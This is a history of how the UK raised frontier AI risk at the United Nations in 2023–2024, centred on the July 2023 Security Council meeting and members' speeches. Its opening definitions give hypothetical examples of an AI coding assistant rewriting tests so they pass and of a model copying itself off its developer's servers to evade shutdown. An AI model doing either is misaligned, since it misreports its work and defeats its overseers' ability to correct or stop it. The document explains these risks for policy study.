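# How the United Kingdom raised frontier AI risk at the United Nations, 2023–2024

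## Britain's turn to frontier AI risk, and the UN bodies it could use

Between April 2023 and December 2024 the United Kingdom used the United Nations to draw other governments' attention to the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, raised the subject at the General Assembly that September. Britain also held a summit outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and took part in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government began this work, and Keir Starmer's Labour government inherited it after the July 2024 election.

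### Frontier AI and its risks

"Frontier AI" was the British government's term for the systems its summit was about. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a roundtable of officials and experts, quotes the official definition: highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that met this definition in 2023 may therefore not meet it a year later. The definition also excludes AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the structure of proteins, because it does only one job, though very well. The government's definition doesn't require a model to be dangerous, but researchers who wanted to regulate frontier AI included possible danger in theirs. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, cites a 2023 paper that reserves the term for models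 with possible dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety".

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. The think tank CEPA reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and warned that it could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. An attacker with such a model would need less skill.

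Misalignment, which needs no attacker, means that a system pursues aims different from those its makers or users intended. For example, a programming assistant told to make some software pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced system. This would happen if a model copied itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and kept running there after the developer tried to shut it down. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, but the two are distinct, since an operator can still switch off a misaligned programming assistant. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), staff at the British institute test whether models can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape their creators' control.

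Diplomats also use "human control" in a different sense when they discuss weapons, to mean that a person decides when a weapon selects and attacks a target. This issue can arise with a drone that runs only a narrow image-recognition program rather than frontier AI, while a general-purpose model could escape its developer's control without a weapon being involved. Governments had debated autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, so many delegations in New York had a settled position on weapons before they had one on frontier AI. The UK government also treated the subjects separately, leaving military AI to a Ministry of Defence policy of June 2022.

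### From the White Paper to the summit announcement

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had already raised extreme risk from AI at the United Nations in 2019, when he asked the General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". No policy followed directly, as Ritchie and colleagues note. Official thinking stayed closer to that of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 had judged the real risks of AI to be mundane, though pressing. The committee also proposed that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. In July 2022 the government told regulators in a policy paper to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

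The UK government's White Paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, continued this approach. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors. AI systems should be safe and secure, their workings should be open and explainable, and they should treat people fairly. Someone should be accountable for them, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision and have it put right. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. The government wanted to regulate the use of AI in particular settings rather than the technology itself. It said specific regulation "would be premature" for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks and that underlie products such as ChatGPT.

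The White Paper did mention extreme risks, in a box about risk assessment. A new central function in government would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and risks to biosecurity. According to the same box, a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. The White Paper also noted that some AI systems make decisions without a human's express intent or ongoing control, but it treated this as a question of who is liable for those decisions. The possibility that people might be unable to regain control did not shape the policy.

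Ten weeks later Sunak announced a summit devoted to AI safety. Ritchie and colleagues begin their explanation with ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022 and which had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. That cannot be the whole of it, since ministers had watched ChatGPT's success for four months when they published the White Paper. The more telling events came in the spring:

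- In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur, was among the signatories.
- In April the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. Its first purpose was largely industrial: "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of reliable models.
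- In May the leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, discussed a shared approach to AI at their summit in Hiroshima.
- On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as running from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".
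- On 30 May the heads of the same companies and many scientists put their names to a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

The UK government's summit announcement of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the experts' warning about extinction risk, the G7 and the Downing Street meeting as background. It is less clear which of them moved Sunak. TIME reports, from two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting, that he invited the company heads to the coming summit and asked why they had signed the warning, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the warning came out six days after the meeting. Either the group was discussing an unpublished text, or the sources conflated two conversations. If the invitation is correctly dated, the summit was in preparation before the warning appeared, and the warning gave Sunak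 a public reason for a decision he had largely made. Ritchie and colleagues add that the company heads argued for Britain to lead an international summit.

Whatever the cause, the change was quick. On 12 June, Sunak told London Tech Week that the pioneers of AI were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", and that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) confirms the date. The government put Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter in March, in charge of the taskforce, turned its work towards safety and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The think tank CLTR (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) was still responding to the consultation on the White Paper, and its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* already listed "heightened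 concern around societal-scale risks from AI" among the major developments since March.

Domestic law changed much less. Just before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and in February 2024 his government conceded only that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto but did not commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. Britain therefore brought the UN a warning and an offer to convene, but no law of its own to recommend.

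Britain was also better placed to convene talks than to control the industry. Most of the leading companies are American, and even DeepMind, based in London, belongs to Google. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. But it did have a permanent seat on the Security Council. When Britain announced the summit on 7 June, it also said that the foreign secretary would convene the Council's first briefing on AI in July, so the UN meeting was part of the plan from the start. The announcement referred only in general terms to "the most significant risks" and to frontier systems, and did not mention loss of control.

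### What the UN bodies can and cannot do

The Security Council has fifteen members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The United Nations Charter requires every member state to carry out the Council's decisions, and once the Council has found a threat to peace it can impose sanctions or authorise force. No other UN body has these powers. A substantive decision needs nine votes, however, and any permanent member can veto it. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, could therefore each block a binding measure on AI, as could Russia. Procedural questions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes, but The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that they cannot be vetoed. This made it much easier for Britain to get a discussion of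 AI than a decision on it, though a briefing produces no agreed text unless the members negotiate one separately.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly may discuss almost anything within the scope of the Charter, but it can only make recommendations to governments. UNA-UK, a British charity that promotes the UN, says that its resolutions can reflect "the weight of world opinion". Better World Campaign's *UN Explained 2025 General Assembly* (2025) likewise says they carry political and moral force. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, states settle most resolutions in informal talks and adopt them without a vote. This favours language that no state strongly objects to. In the general debate, the yearly session of speeches by leaders and ministers, other states do not have to agree to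 the words, so a minister can say whatever the government wishes, but the speech does not commit other states.

A negotiated compact falls between a speech and a treaty. Governments send in their views, and the diplomats who lead the talks use them to write the first full text, called the zero draft. Delegations then negotiate successive versions until the Assembly can adopt one. The compact binds neither states nor companies, but governments can use it to record concerns they share and to promise new institutions, which the Assembly has the power to create. The UN Scientific Panel (the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) began as such a promise in the Global Digital Compact. Every phrase needs wide support. A state that wants "loss of control" in the text has to persuade, among others, the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, whose members may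 care more about access to the technology.

The presidency of the Security Council gave Britain an opening that did not depend on such bargaining. It passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order, as Wikipedia's *Presidency of the United Nations Security Council* describes. With fifteen members, each turn comes about every fifteen months. Permanent members get turns no more often than elected ones, but they keep getting them, while an elected member might hold the presidency only once before its term ends. Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods* explains that each president picks one or more "signature events" on themes of its own, which are included in the programme of work the members adopt. The president also circulates a concept note setting out the theme and guiding questions, and can have a minister preside.

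As Security Council president in July 2023, Britain chose to hold meetings on Ukraine and AI on consecutive days. James Kariuki, its deputy ambassador, told PassBlue, an independent news site that covers the UN, that the secretary-general and two AI experts would brief the Council (*The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*). The United States later used the presidency similarly, to "build on efforts for ethical AI governance", according to Better World Campaign's *UN Explained 2025 Security Council* (2025). The presidency brings attention and some say over how a subject is framed, but it adds no votes and obliges the other fourteen members to do nothing beyond meeting.

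### The British interventions in order

Cleverly and Dowden both spoke at the UN before the Bletchley summit, when they were still preparing its agenda and had no results to report. On the day of the Council meeting, the UK government's press release, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, described the summit as an autumn event that would "consider the risks of AI". A week after Dowden's speech, O'Sullivan (2023) still wrote about the summit in the future tense in *AI Safety Summit*, an article for the think tank Chatham House. Governments at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and only then could British diplomats cite it as something other governments had already accepted.

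| Date | British intervention | Where |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Sends its submission to the Global Digital Compact consultation | UN compact talks |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the AI safety summit; the same release announces the July Council briefing | Outside the UN |
| 18 July 2023 | Cleverly chairs the first Security Council meeting on AI | Security Council |
| 22 September 2023 | Dowden speaks in the general debate | General Assembly |
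| 1–2 November 2023 | Hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Outside the UN |
| 21 March 2024 | Co-sponsors the US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | General Assembly |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Co-hosts the second AI summit, in Seoul | Outside the UN |
| 22 September 2024 | Joins in adopting the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex | General Assembly |
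| 26 September 2024 | Starmer speaks in the general debate | General Assembly |
| 19 December 2024 | Takes part in a Security Council briefing on AI under the US presidency | Security Council |

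## The Security Council meeting of July 2023: how Britain set it up and what Cleverly said

### The choice of theme

James Kariuki, the deputy ambassador, told PassBlue on 27 June why Britain was pairing Ukraine and AI in its July programme. He said the presidency would deal with the greatest threats to peace "of today and tomorrow", with the war in Ukraine as the current threat and AI as a future one. On AI, Britain hoped to "rally international cooperation around future technologies". During its previous presidency, fifteen months earlier, it had concentrated on sexual violence in conflict and on the Covid-19 pandemic in war zones.

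The Security Council had discussed technology before, but it had never held a formal meeting on AI alone. Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) lists Council meetings on cybersecurity in June 2021, on technology and peacekeeping in August 2021, and on technology and security in May 2022. Speakers had raised AI at some of them. China had also organised an informal discussion of emerging technologies with Kenya and Mexico in 2021. Britain placed the July 2023 meeting under "Maintenance of international peace and security", an existing agenda item broad enough for almost any theme, so it did not have to ask the other members to accept a new item.

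Britain's stated aims were modest. Kariuki wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how countries could cooperate to make its use safe and responsible. Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, announced the meeting at a press conference on 3 July as "our signature event this month" (UNifeed, *UN / UK PRESSER*, 2023). She said that the fifteen members would listen to experts and start a discussion, and that the summit later in the year would allow a "truly global" one (VOA, *UN to Hold First Meeting on Potential AI Threats to Global Peace*, 2023).

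Two weeks before the AI meeting, a journalist asked Woodward to say more about it. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July* records two examples of risk that she gave: unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons. Both concern human control over weapons rather than loss of control over AI, so the ambassador was presenting AI to the UN press mainly as an arms issue.

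Some campaigners wanted much more. On 13 July, as PauseAI (2023) had announced, volunteers from a new group protested outside the Foreign Office in London, urging the Council to impose a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. A parliamentarian had already asked the government whether it would work with partners on the Council towards the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. In its reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, the government acknowledged that Britain would have to adapt its regulation as AI grew more powerful, but pointed out that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government".

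### The concept note

Britain set out its theme in a concept note annexed to Woodward's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). The UN issued the letter as document S/2023/528 on 17 July, the day before the meeting. The note starts with foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a forecast that the market for generative AI would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032. It then gives roughly equal space to opportunities and risks.

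Most of the opportunities are practical aids to the UN's own work. AI could help monitors spot ceasefire breaches as they happen, make mine clearance more accurate, or let mediators consult large groups of people in their own dialects. The UN refugee agency was already using one example, Project Jetson, to forecast where people would flee. None of these uses depends on the kind of system that had alarmed the experts in May, but they gave all fifteen delegations something to discuss, whatever their views on frontier AI.

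The passage on risks opens with the sentence that comes closest to describing loss of control. The British diplomats wrote that "many leading experts" had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could "endanger humanity". They reported this warning without endorsing it and did not explain how the danger would arise. A delegate could have taken it to mean terrorists with a powerful tool, an accident, or a system that people were unable to switch off.

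The next sentence defines "AI frontier risks" as those that come with "new capabilities enabled by the most recent advances". Its examples are the intersection of AI and biosecurity, the misuse of advanced systems for cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy, and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The definition is broad enough to include loss of control, since a system's ability to deceive its developer or copy itself to other computers would also be a new capability. But apart from biosecurity, which could include a laboratory accident, the examples describe harm that people do with AI, so a diplomat who knew the subject only from this paper would have concluded that frontier risk meant misuse.

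The definition also partly separates frontier risks from the danger to humanity. Frontier risks come from the latest advances, which already exist, while the experts' warning concerns future systems. This gap could close because the official definition of frontier AI changes with each more capable model, but the concept note does not make this connection.

Three further paragraphs deal with armed forces, disinformation and the security of AI systems themselves. On disinformation, the diplomats cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work. On security, they warned that malign actors could hijack a poorly protected system and manipulate it or shut it down. Loss of control is almost the opposite problem, because the system's own operators cannot shut it down. The diplomats ended the security paragraph by asking designers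 to guard against "both unintentional and malicious acts". Nothing around the phrase suggests that "unintentional" includes a training error that leaves a model with the wrong aims, though the word could be stretched to cover one.

Woodward's note ends with guiding questions for the speakers, which in shortened form were:

- How can Council members promote the safe and responsible development of AI to maintain peace, while using it for sustainable development?
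- How can AI improve the UN's tools for peace and security, and what precautions might peace operations need against its effects?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts and instability worse?

None of them is about loss of control. A delegation could raise it under "safe and responsible development", as Mozambique's deputy foreign minister did, but Britain had not prompted anyone to. The diplomats suggested only small steps for the Council itself, such as affirming the value of international cooperation and taking account of AI in the mandates and resolutions it was already writing.

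Britain probably left loss of control out of its concept note because of the Council's mandate. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before the meeting, said members were likely to disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI at all. Ceasefires, deepfakes and weapons of mass destruction clearly fell within its mandate, but members with doubts could easily have objected to a warning about systems that did not yet exist. Negotiation does not explain the omission, because other members do not have to approve a concept note. The subject was not new to the UN either, since António Guterres, the secretary-general, had cited the experts' warning of an existential threat in June.

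### The guests and the format

Britain changed its choice of experts before the meeting. At the start of July, Security Council Report expected Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 14 July, Woodward's concept note named Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both of whom spoke at the meeting. With the change, Britain lost Hassabis, one of the company heads who had signed the May statement on extinction.

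Zeng's inclusion suited British policy towards China. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation* described him as co-director of a China-UK research centre for AI ethics and governance. Shortly before the meeting, Cleverly told ITV News that Britain, China and every other country had "a real incentive to work collaboratively". Tullis (2023), in *The UK wants to work with China on AI*, contrasted this remark with fears that such collaboration could compromise security. Zeng told the Council that he was giving his "personal view", so his warnings do not represent the position of the Chinese government, whose ambassador spoke separately.

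The meeting was a briefing, in which only invited experts and Council members speak, so the 178 UN members outside the Council could only watch. Four days earlier, Britain had held an open debate on sexual violence in conflict, a format that lets other UN members take part. Both experts spoke by video link (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). Cleverly and Woodward shared the chair. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates sent junior ministers, and diplomats based in New York represented the remaining members.

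Britain did not seek an agreed text, such as a resolution or a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members. More than two weeks before the meeting, Security Council Report wrote that "No outcome is anticipated". Britain thus avoided a negotiation in which any member could have weakened the wording, and the risk of a veto on a resolution. It also meant that no other government had to commit itself to anything. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows what each speaker said but is not binding.

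### Cleverly's statement

Cleverly spoke for Britain after Guterres and the two experts and before the other members. The government's published text of his speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, is almost identical to the UN's record. He opened with Alan Turing and Christopher Strachey, two British pioneers of computing, and then turned to the benefits of AI: medical discoveries, higher productivity, help with climate change and corruption, and less violent conflict. He said the scale of the coming changes was "impossible for us to comprehend fully", but the gains would "surely be immense".

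Cleverly spent fewer than a hundred words on the risks. He said AI could strengthen or upset strategic stability, the balance in which no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first. It challenged assumptions about defence and deterrence, and it raised "moral questions about accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield". He was most definite about disinformation, saying there could "already be no doubt" that AI was changing its speed, scale and spread, with very harmful results for democracy. AI could also help states and other groups in a "reckless quest" for weapons of mass destruction, although it could help to stop such weapons spreading too.

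He then gave four "irreducible" principles for AI. It should be open, meaning that it supports freedom and democracy, and responsible, meaning that it is consistent with the rule of law and human rights. It should be secure, meaning that it is "safe and predictable by design" and protects property rights, privacy and national security. And it should be resilient, so that the public trusts it and critical systems are protected. The first principle follows a theme of Britain's International Technology Strategy, which Cleverly helped launch in March 2023 and which promised to promote freedom and opportunity through technology.

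The phrase "safe and predictable by design" is the closest Cleverly came to mentioning loss of control. Predictability can help with control, because developers who could predict how a model will behave might discover before its release that it resists correction, and could then hold it back. But the two are different properties. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, yet anyone can close it, and a system that reliably evaded every attempt to stop it would be predictable but out of control. Cleverly did not say what would go wrong if AI were unpredictable, and because he placed the phrase next to property rights and privacy, most listeners probably took it as a demand for reliable products.

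Cleverly might also have been referring to extinction risk when he said AI companies would have to work with governments to "minimise the risks to humanity". Listeners who knew of the extinction statement in May could have understood him that way, but others would have thought he meant the risks he had just named, which were instability, disinformation and weapons.

The statement therefore contains no claim that people could lose control of AI. It also omits the word "frontier", which the diplomats had used in the concept note. When Cleverly announced the autumn summit to the Council, he said its aim was to "consider the risks of AI" and decide how to reduce them together. The UK government press release for the same day was more specific and referred to risks "particularly at the frontier of the technology".

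The occasion may partly explain why Cleverly kept to dangers that the Council already recognised. He was chairing the meeting and trying to attract guests to a summit, and he closed by calling for "global unity on essential principles" and quoting Brutus in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* on the tide that "leads to fortune". A speech about machines escaping human control would have fitted badly with that ending. Still, Dowden made that argument at the General Assembly two months later, and in 2025 another deputy prime minister told the Council that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "on the horizon" (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*).

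### What Clark and Zeng told the Council

Clark's main argument was that governments could not leave AI development to a small number of competing companies, including his own. He said that only companies had the computers, data and money to build the most capable systems, and he expected that to continue. He asked the members to think of AI as a kind of labour that customers can buy at the speed of a computer, that keeps getting cheaper and more skilled, and that gives political influence to whoever sells it.

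Clark said that the threats to peace came from misuse and unpredictability, and that the small number of developers made the situation more fragile. His example of misuse was a system that helps scientists understand biology but could also help someone build a biological weapon. He went further than Cleverly on unpredictability. He said that developers did not understand their own systems, "as though we are building engines without understanding the science of combustion", and that users would find purposes the developers had not foreseen. A harder problem, he said, was "chaotic or unpredictable behaviour", in which a system shows problems after release that nobody noticed during development. *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), the version he published himself, refers to "subtle problems or tendencies" that had not appeared in the laboratory. Such a hidden tendency could be misalignment,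 but Clark did not say that it might leave people unable to stop the system.

Clark proposed testing as the remedy. He said there were no standards or even best practices for checking the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, so governments had to rely on what companies told them. He wanted states to invest in their own ways of evaluating the systems before they attempted grand policies. This fitted British plans well, since the government's new taskforce was to do safety research on the companies' models. Clark also named the British summit among the initiatives that encouraged him.

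Clark did not mention extinction, although the head of Anthropic had signed the statement in May. *Thoughts on yesterday's UN Security Council meeting on AI*, a campaigner's post written the next day, criticised him for this and estimated that about 1% of the meeting was devoted to extinction from uncontrollable AI. That figure is a rough impression from someone who thought the share should have been 99%. Clark had a reason for his emphasis. In the preface to his remarks, he argued that even a complete solution to the safety problem might not mean much if power over AI stayed so concentrated, because society would become too unstable, though he knew that people who worked on AI safety might dispute this.

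Zeng did speak of extinction. He argued that AI programs of the time, such as ChatGPT, processed information without understanding it, so nobody should trust them to replace human decisions. From this he concluded that AI should never pretend to be human and that governments should not use it to automate diplomacy. He also concluded that people had to keep "adequate, effective and responsible" control of every weapon that used AI, without being so overloaded with information that their control became a formality, and that decisions on nuclear weapons had to remain with humans.

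Zeng then told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, people had no protection against systems that exploit human weaknesses, and such a system would not know what death is. This argument is thin because he did not explain how that manipulation would lead to extinction. His long-term argument is clearer. He said humans had "not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades. This is a worry about misalignment in a system more capable than its makers. It also implies loss of control, though Zeng did not say so, because a superintelligence that people could still switch off would be much less dangerous.

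His published text is blunter than the UN's record. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) describes the risk as AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, quoted this sentence in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

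Zeng also suggested a working group on AI for peace and security, which would study near-term and long-term problems and advise the Council's members. He thought specialists would find it easier to reach agreement on scientific grounds. This was the only proposal from either expert that would have changed the Council's own work. Cleverly thanked him and went straight on to the British statement, which did not mention a working group.

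The strongest warnings from the British side that morning thus came from its guests. By inviting Zeng, Britain put human extinction on the Council's record without having to defend the claim itself. Britain probably did not intend this, since Zeng was a replacement and the concept note had steered speakers toward other topics. The warning made little impression at first. Lederer's Associated Press report led with Clark's distrust of the big companies and included Zeng's points about the working group and the need for human control of weapons, but not extinction. The Millennium Project's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (2023) noted that Zeng had mentioned superintelligence, but that no speaker had distinguished it from today's narrow AI or the general AI that might come in between. At a later Council discussion, a British diplomat looking back on the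 July meeting recalled disinformation as the common concern (Woodifield, in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*).

### The complaint about autonomous weapons

Cleverly also disappointed people who wanted him to talk about weapons. Early in July, Woodward had told Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK that the meeting would concentrate on "autonomous weapons and nuclear". After the meeting, UNA-UK complained in *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023) that the foreign secretary had touched only briefly on accountability for decisions in battle and had not explicitly mentioned autonomous weapons. The charity said it would follow this up and hoped that Britain would support work on a treaty in the General Assembly, because the talks in Geneva had reached a dead end.

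The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the concept note of 14 July, which does not mention autonomous weapons or AI in command of nuclear weapons, the two examples Woodward had given the press eleven days earlier. Cleverly's remarks on deterrence and strategic stability relate to nuclear arms, but he did not say, as Guterres and Zeng both did, that a human should always decide on their use.

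Britain came closest to answering in October, when it replied to a different appeal. UNA-UK's *Open Letter*, written with human rights organisations, asked Cleverly to support a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons proposed by Austria and other states. The Foreign Office replied that Britain was "considering the resolution seriously" and had discussed the text with its sponsors. According to UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*, the Foreign Office also maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and again named Geneva as the place to make progress.

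## How the other Council members answered

The other fourteen Council members all spoke after Cleverly. The meeting ended with no vote and no agreed text, so their speeches are the best evidence of which members shared which concerns. All fourteen warned that people would misuse AI, and nine asked for human control over weapons or for rules on autonomous weapons. Only China, Mozambique and Ecuador clearly raised the possibility of people losing control of AI itself.

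### A rule for counting

The UN Security Council's verbatim record gives each speech in full. The count below asks whether a speaker raised any of these concerns:

- **Loss of control or catastrophe from general AI:** people might lose control of AI, or general AI might cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.
- **Human control over weapons:** people should decide on the use of force or answer for it, or governments should agree rules on autonomous weapons.
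- **Misuse:** governments, criminals or others will misuse AI.
- **Only bias and development:** the speaker raises none of the other three and keeps to discrimination, unequal access or economic growth.

A speech can fall under more than one of the first three categories. A warning reported from someone else counts only if the speaker accepts it. Quotations from a chatbot do not count, which affects two speeches. Sérgio França Danese, the Brazilian ambassador, opened with a paragraph from ChatGPT to show how sophisticated such tools had become. Dmitry Polyanskiy of Russia read out an AI system's list of security threats as part of his argument that the link between AI and security was artificial.

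No speech fell into the last group. The United Arab Emirates came closest. Its minister discussed bias and the danger of over-regulating emerging economies, but also warned of attacks on critical infrastructure. All fourteen members raised misuse, so the table shows only the first two concerns.

| Member | Loss of control or catastrophe | Human control over weapons | In the speaker's words |
|---|---|---|---|
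| China | Yes | Yes | "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" |
| Mozambique | Yes | No | "capabilities that surpass the understanding and control of their creators" |
| Ecuador | Yes | Yes | "serve us rather than destroy us" |
| Japan | Borderline | Yes | "Human beings can and should control AI" |
| Albania | Borderline | No | "the risks that AI may pose for our civilization" |
| Brazil | No | Yes | "There can be no substitute for human judgment and accountability" |
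| France | No | Yes | "generative artificial intelligence can intensify information warfare" |
| Gabon | No | No | "Terrorist and criminal groups can take advantage" |
| Ghana | No | Yes | "non-human control over these weapons systems" |
| Malta | No | Yes | "machines cannot make human-like decisions" |
| Russia | No | No | "the unscrupulous champions of AI among the so-called advanced democracies" |
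| Switzerland | No | Yes | "to develop prohibitions and restrictions" |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | "targeting critical infrastructure and fabricating false narratives" |
| United States | No | Yes | "accountable to a human chain of command" |

Three of the other fourteen members, China, Mozambique and Ecuador, raised the risk of losing control of AI. The other eleven did not necessarily dismiss it. The guiding questions in Britain's concept note left out loss of control, and nobody argued that people would always be able to control AI. Cleverly's own speech would not count as raising the risk under the rule used for this count. Because China, Mozambique and Ecuador went further than Britain, their speeches are not evidence that Britain had persuaded them.

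The UN's same-day press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, would give a different count. It omits China's remarks about control, Ecuador's remarks about alignment, and the objections Brazil and Ghana made to the Council as a forum. It also attributes the chatbot's warning about autonomous weapons to Polyanskiy himself.

### China, Mozambique and Ecuador

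Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, offered five principles, the second of which was "safety and controllability". He wanted systems for warning of risks and responding to them, and testing throughout the life of an AI system. In the UN's English translation, he said that people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". But the Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), uses 停止键, "stop button". Zhang (2023) also used "stop button" in English in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. The difference matters because "pause" could recall the Future of Life Institute's open letter, while Zhang was asking for the power to stop a system, which people would lack if they had lost control of it.

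He was less clear about what might go wrong. In the same passage he said that "autonomous machine killing" must not occur, so he may partly have had weapons in mind. He had already named misuse by terrorists and extremists as the threat to peace. Other Chinese statements make the broader reading plausible. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 Chinese technical standard that told companies to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are in the Chinese government. They also found Chinese rules against AI output that departs from socialist values, so "controllable" AI could mean AI that follows the Communist Party's positions.

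Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, gave the fullest account of loss of control. He said people had begun to fear that AI was advancing too fast to remain "safely controllable", and that this caution was justified. He warned that some models already had abilities their makers neither understood nor controlled, which could lead to "catastrophic outcomes". He compared the situation to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a pupil enchants a broom to fetch water and does not know the spell to stop it. The comparison fits well because no one in the story intends harm, and Gonçalves did distinguish accidents from misuse. But he overstated what AI could do in 2023 when he described models as "self-programming machines" that were continuously improving themselves, since engineers still designed and ran their training.

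His proposal was more cautious than his diagnosis. He said governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI "in the event that credible evidence emerges" of an existential risk. The UN's press officers left out this condition and wrote that he had noted "credible evidence" of a real risk. Under his proposal, governments would first have to agree on what counted as credible evidence. Some might accept a laboratory test in which a model resisted being shut down, while others might wait for an accident outside the laboratory, when a treaty would come too late if the accident could not be reversed.

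Hernán Pérez Loose, the Ecuadorian ambassador, ended his speech with the "problem of alignment", which he defined as ensuring that AI's discoveries serve people and do not destroy them. No other member named this research problem. His definition covers only what AI discovers, not its aims. He added that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had asked themselves the same question. That comparison suggests he had misuse in mind, since an atomic bomb has no aims of its own and the danger lies in what governments do with it. Even so, he endorsed the concern about alignment himself, calling it "the challenge that lies ahead of us today". He also spoke of an "existential challenge" that the Council could not neglect, but he was referring to robots in war. Unlike Gonçalves, he wanted a legally binding international framework for AI without waiting for further evidence.

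### The borderline cases and Britain's allies

Takei Shunsuke, Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, asked whether people had "the self-discipline to control" AI, and said that humans should control it, "not the other way around". He seems to have been describing how people ought to use AI, though the second remark, taken alone, implies that AI could come to control people. He went on to explain "human-centric" AI as AI that respects democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and he gave his political motto as "instead of worrying, deal with it".

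Ferit Hoxha, the Albanian ambassador, said that "some, more alarmist" had warned of risks to civilisation. The word "alarmist" suggests that he did not share their view, but he took one of the reasons for it seriously. He said that the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models reach their results, and that this rightly raised serious questions. He also discussed discrimination and people using AI to cause harm, and said the second was far harder to prevent.

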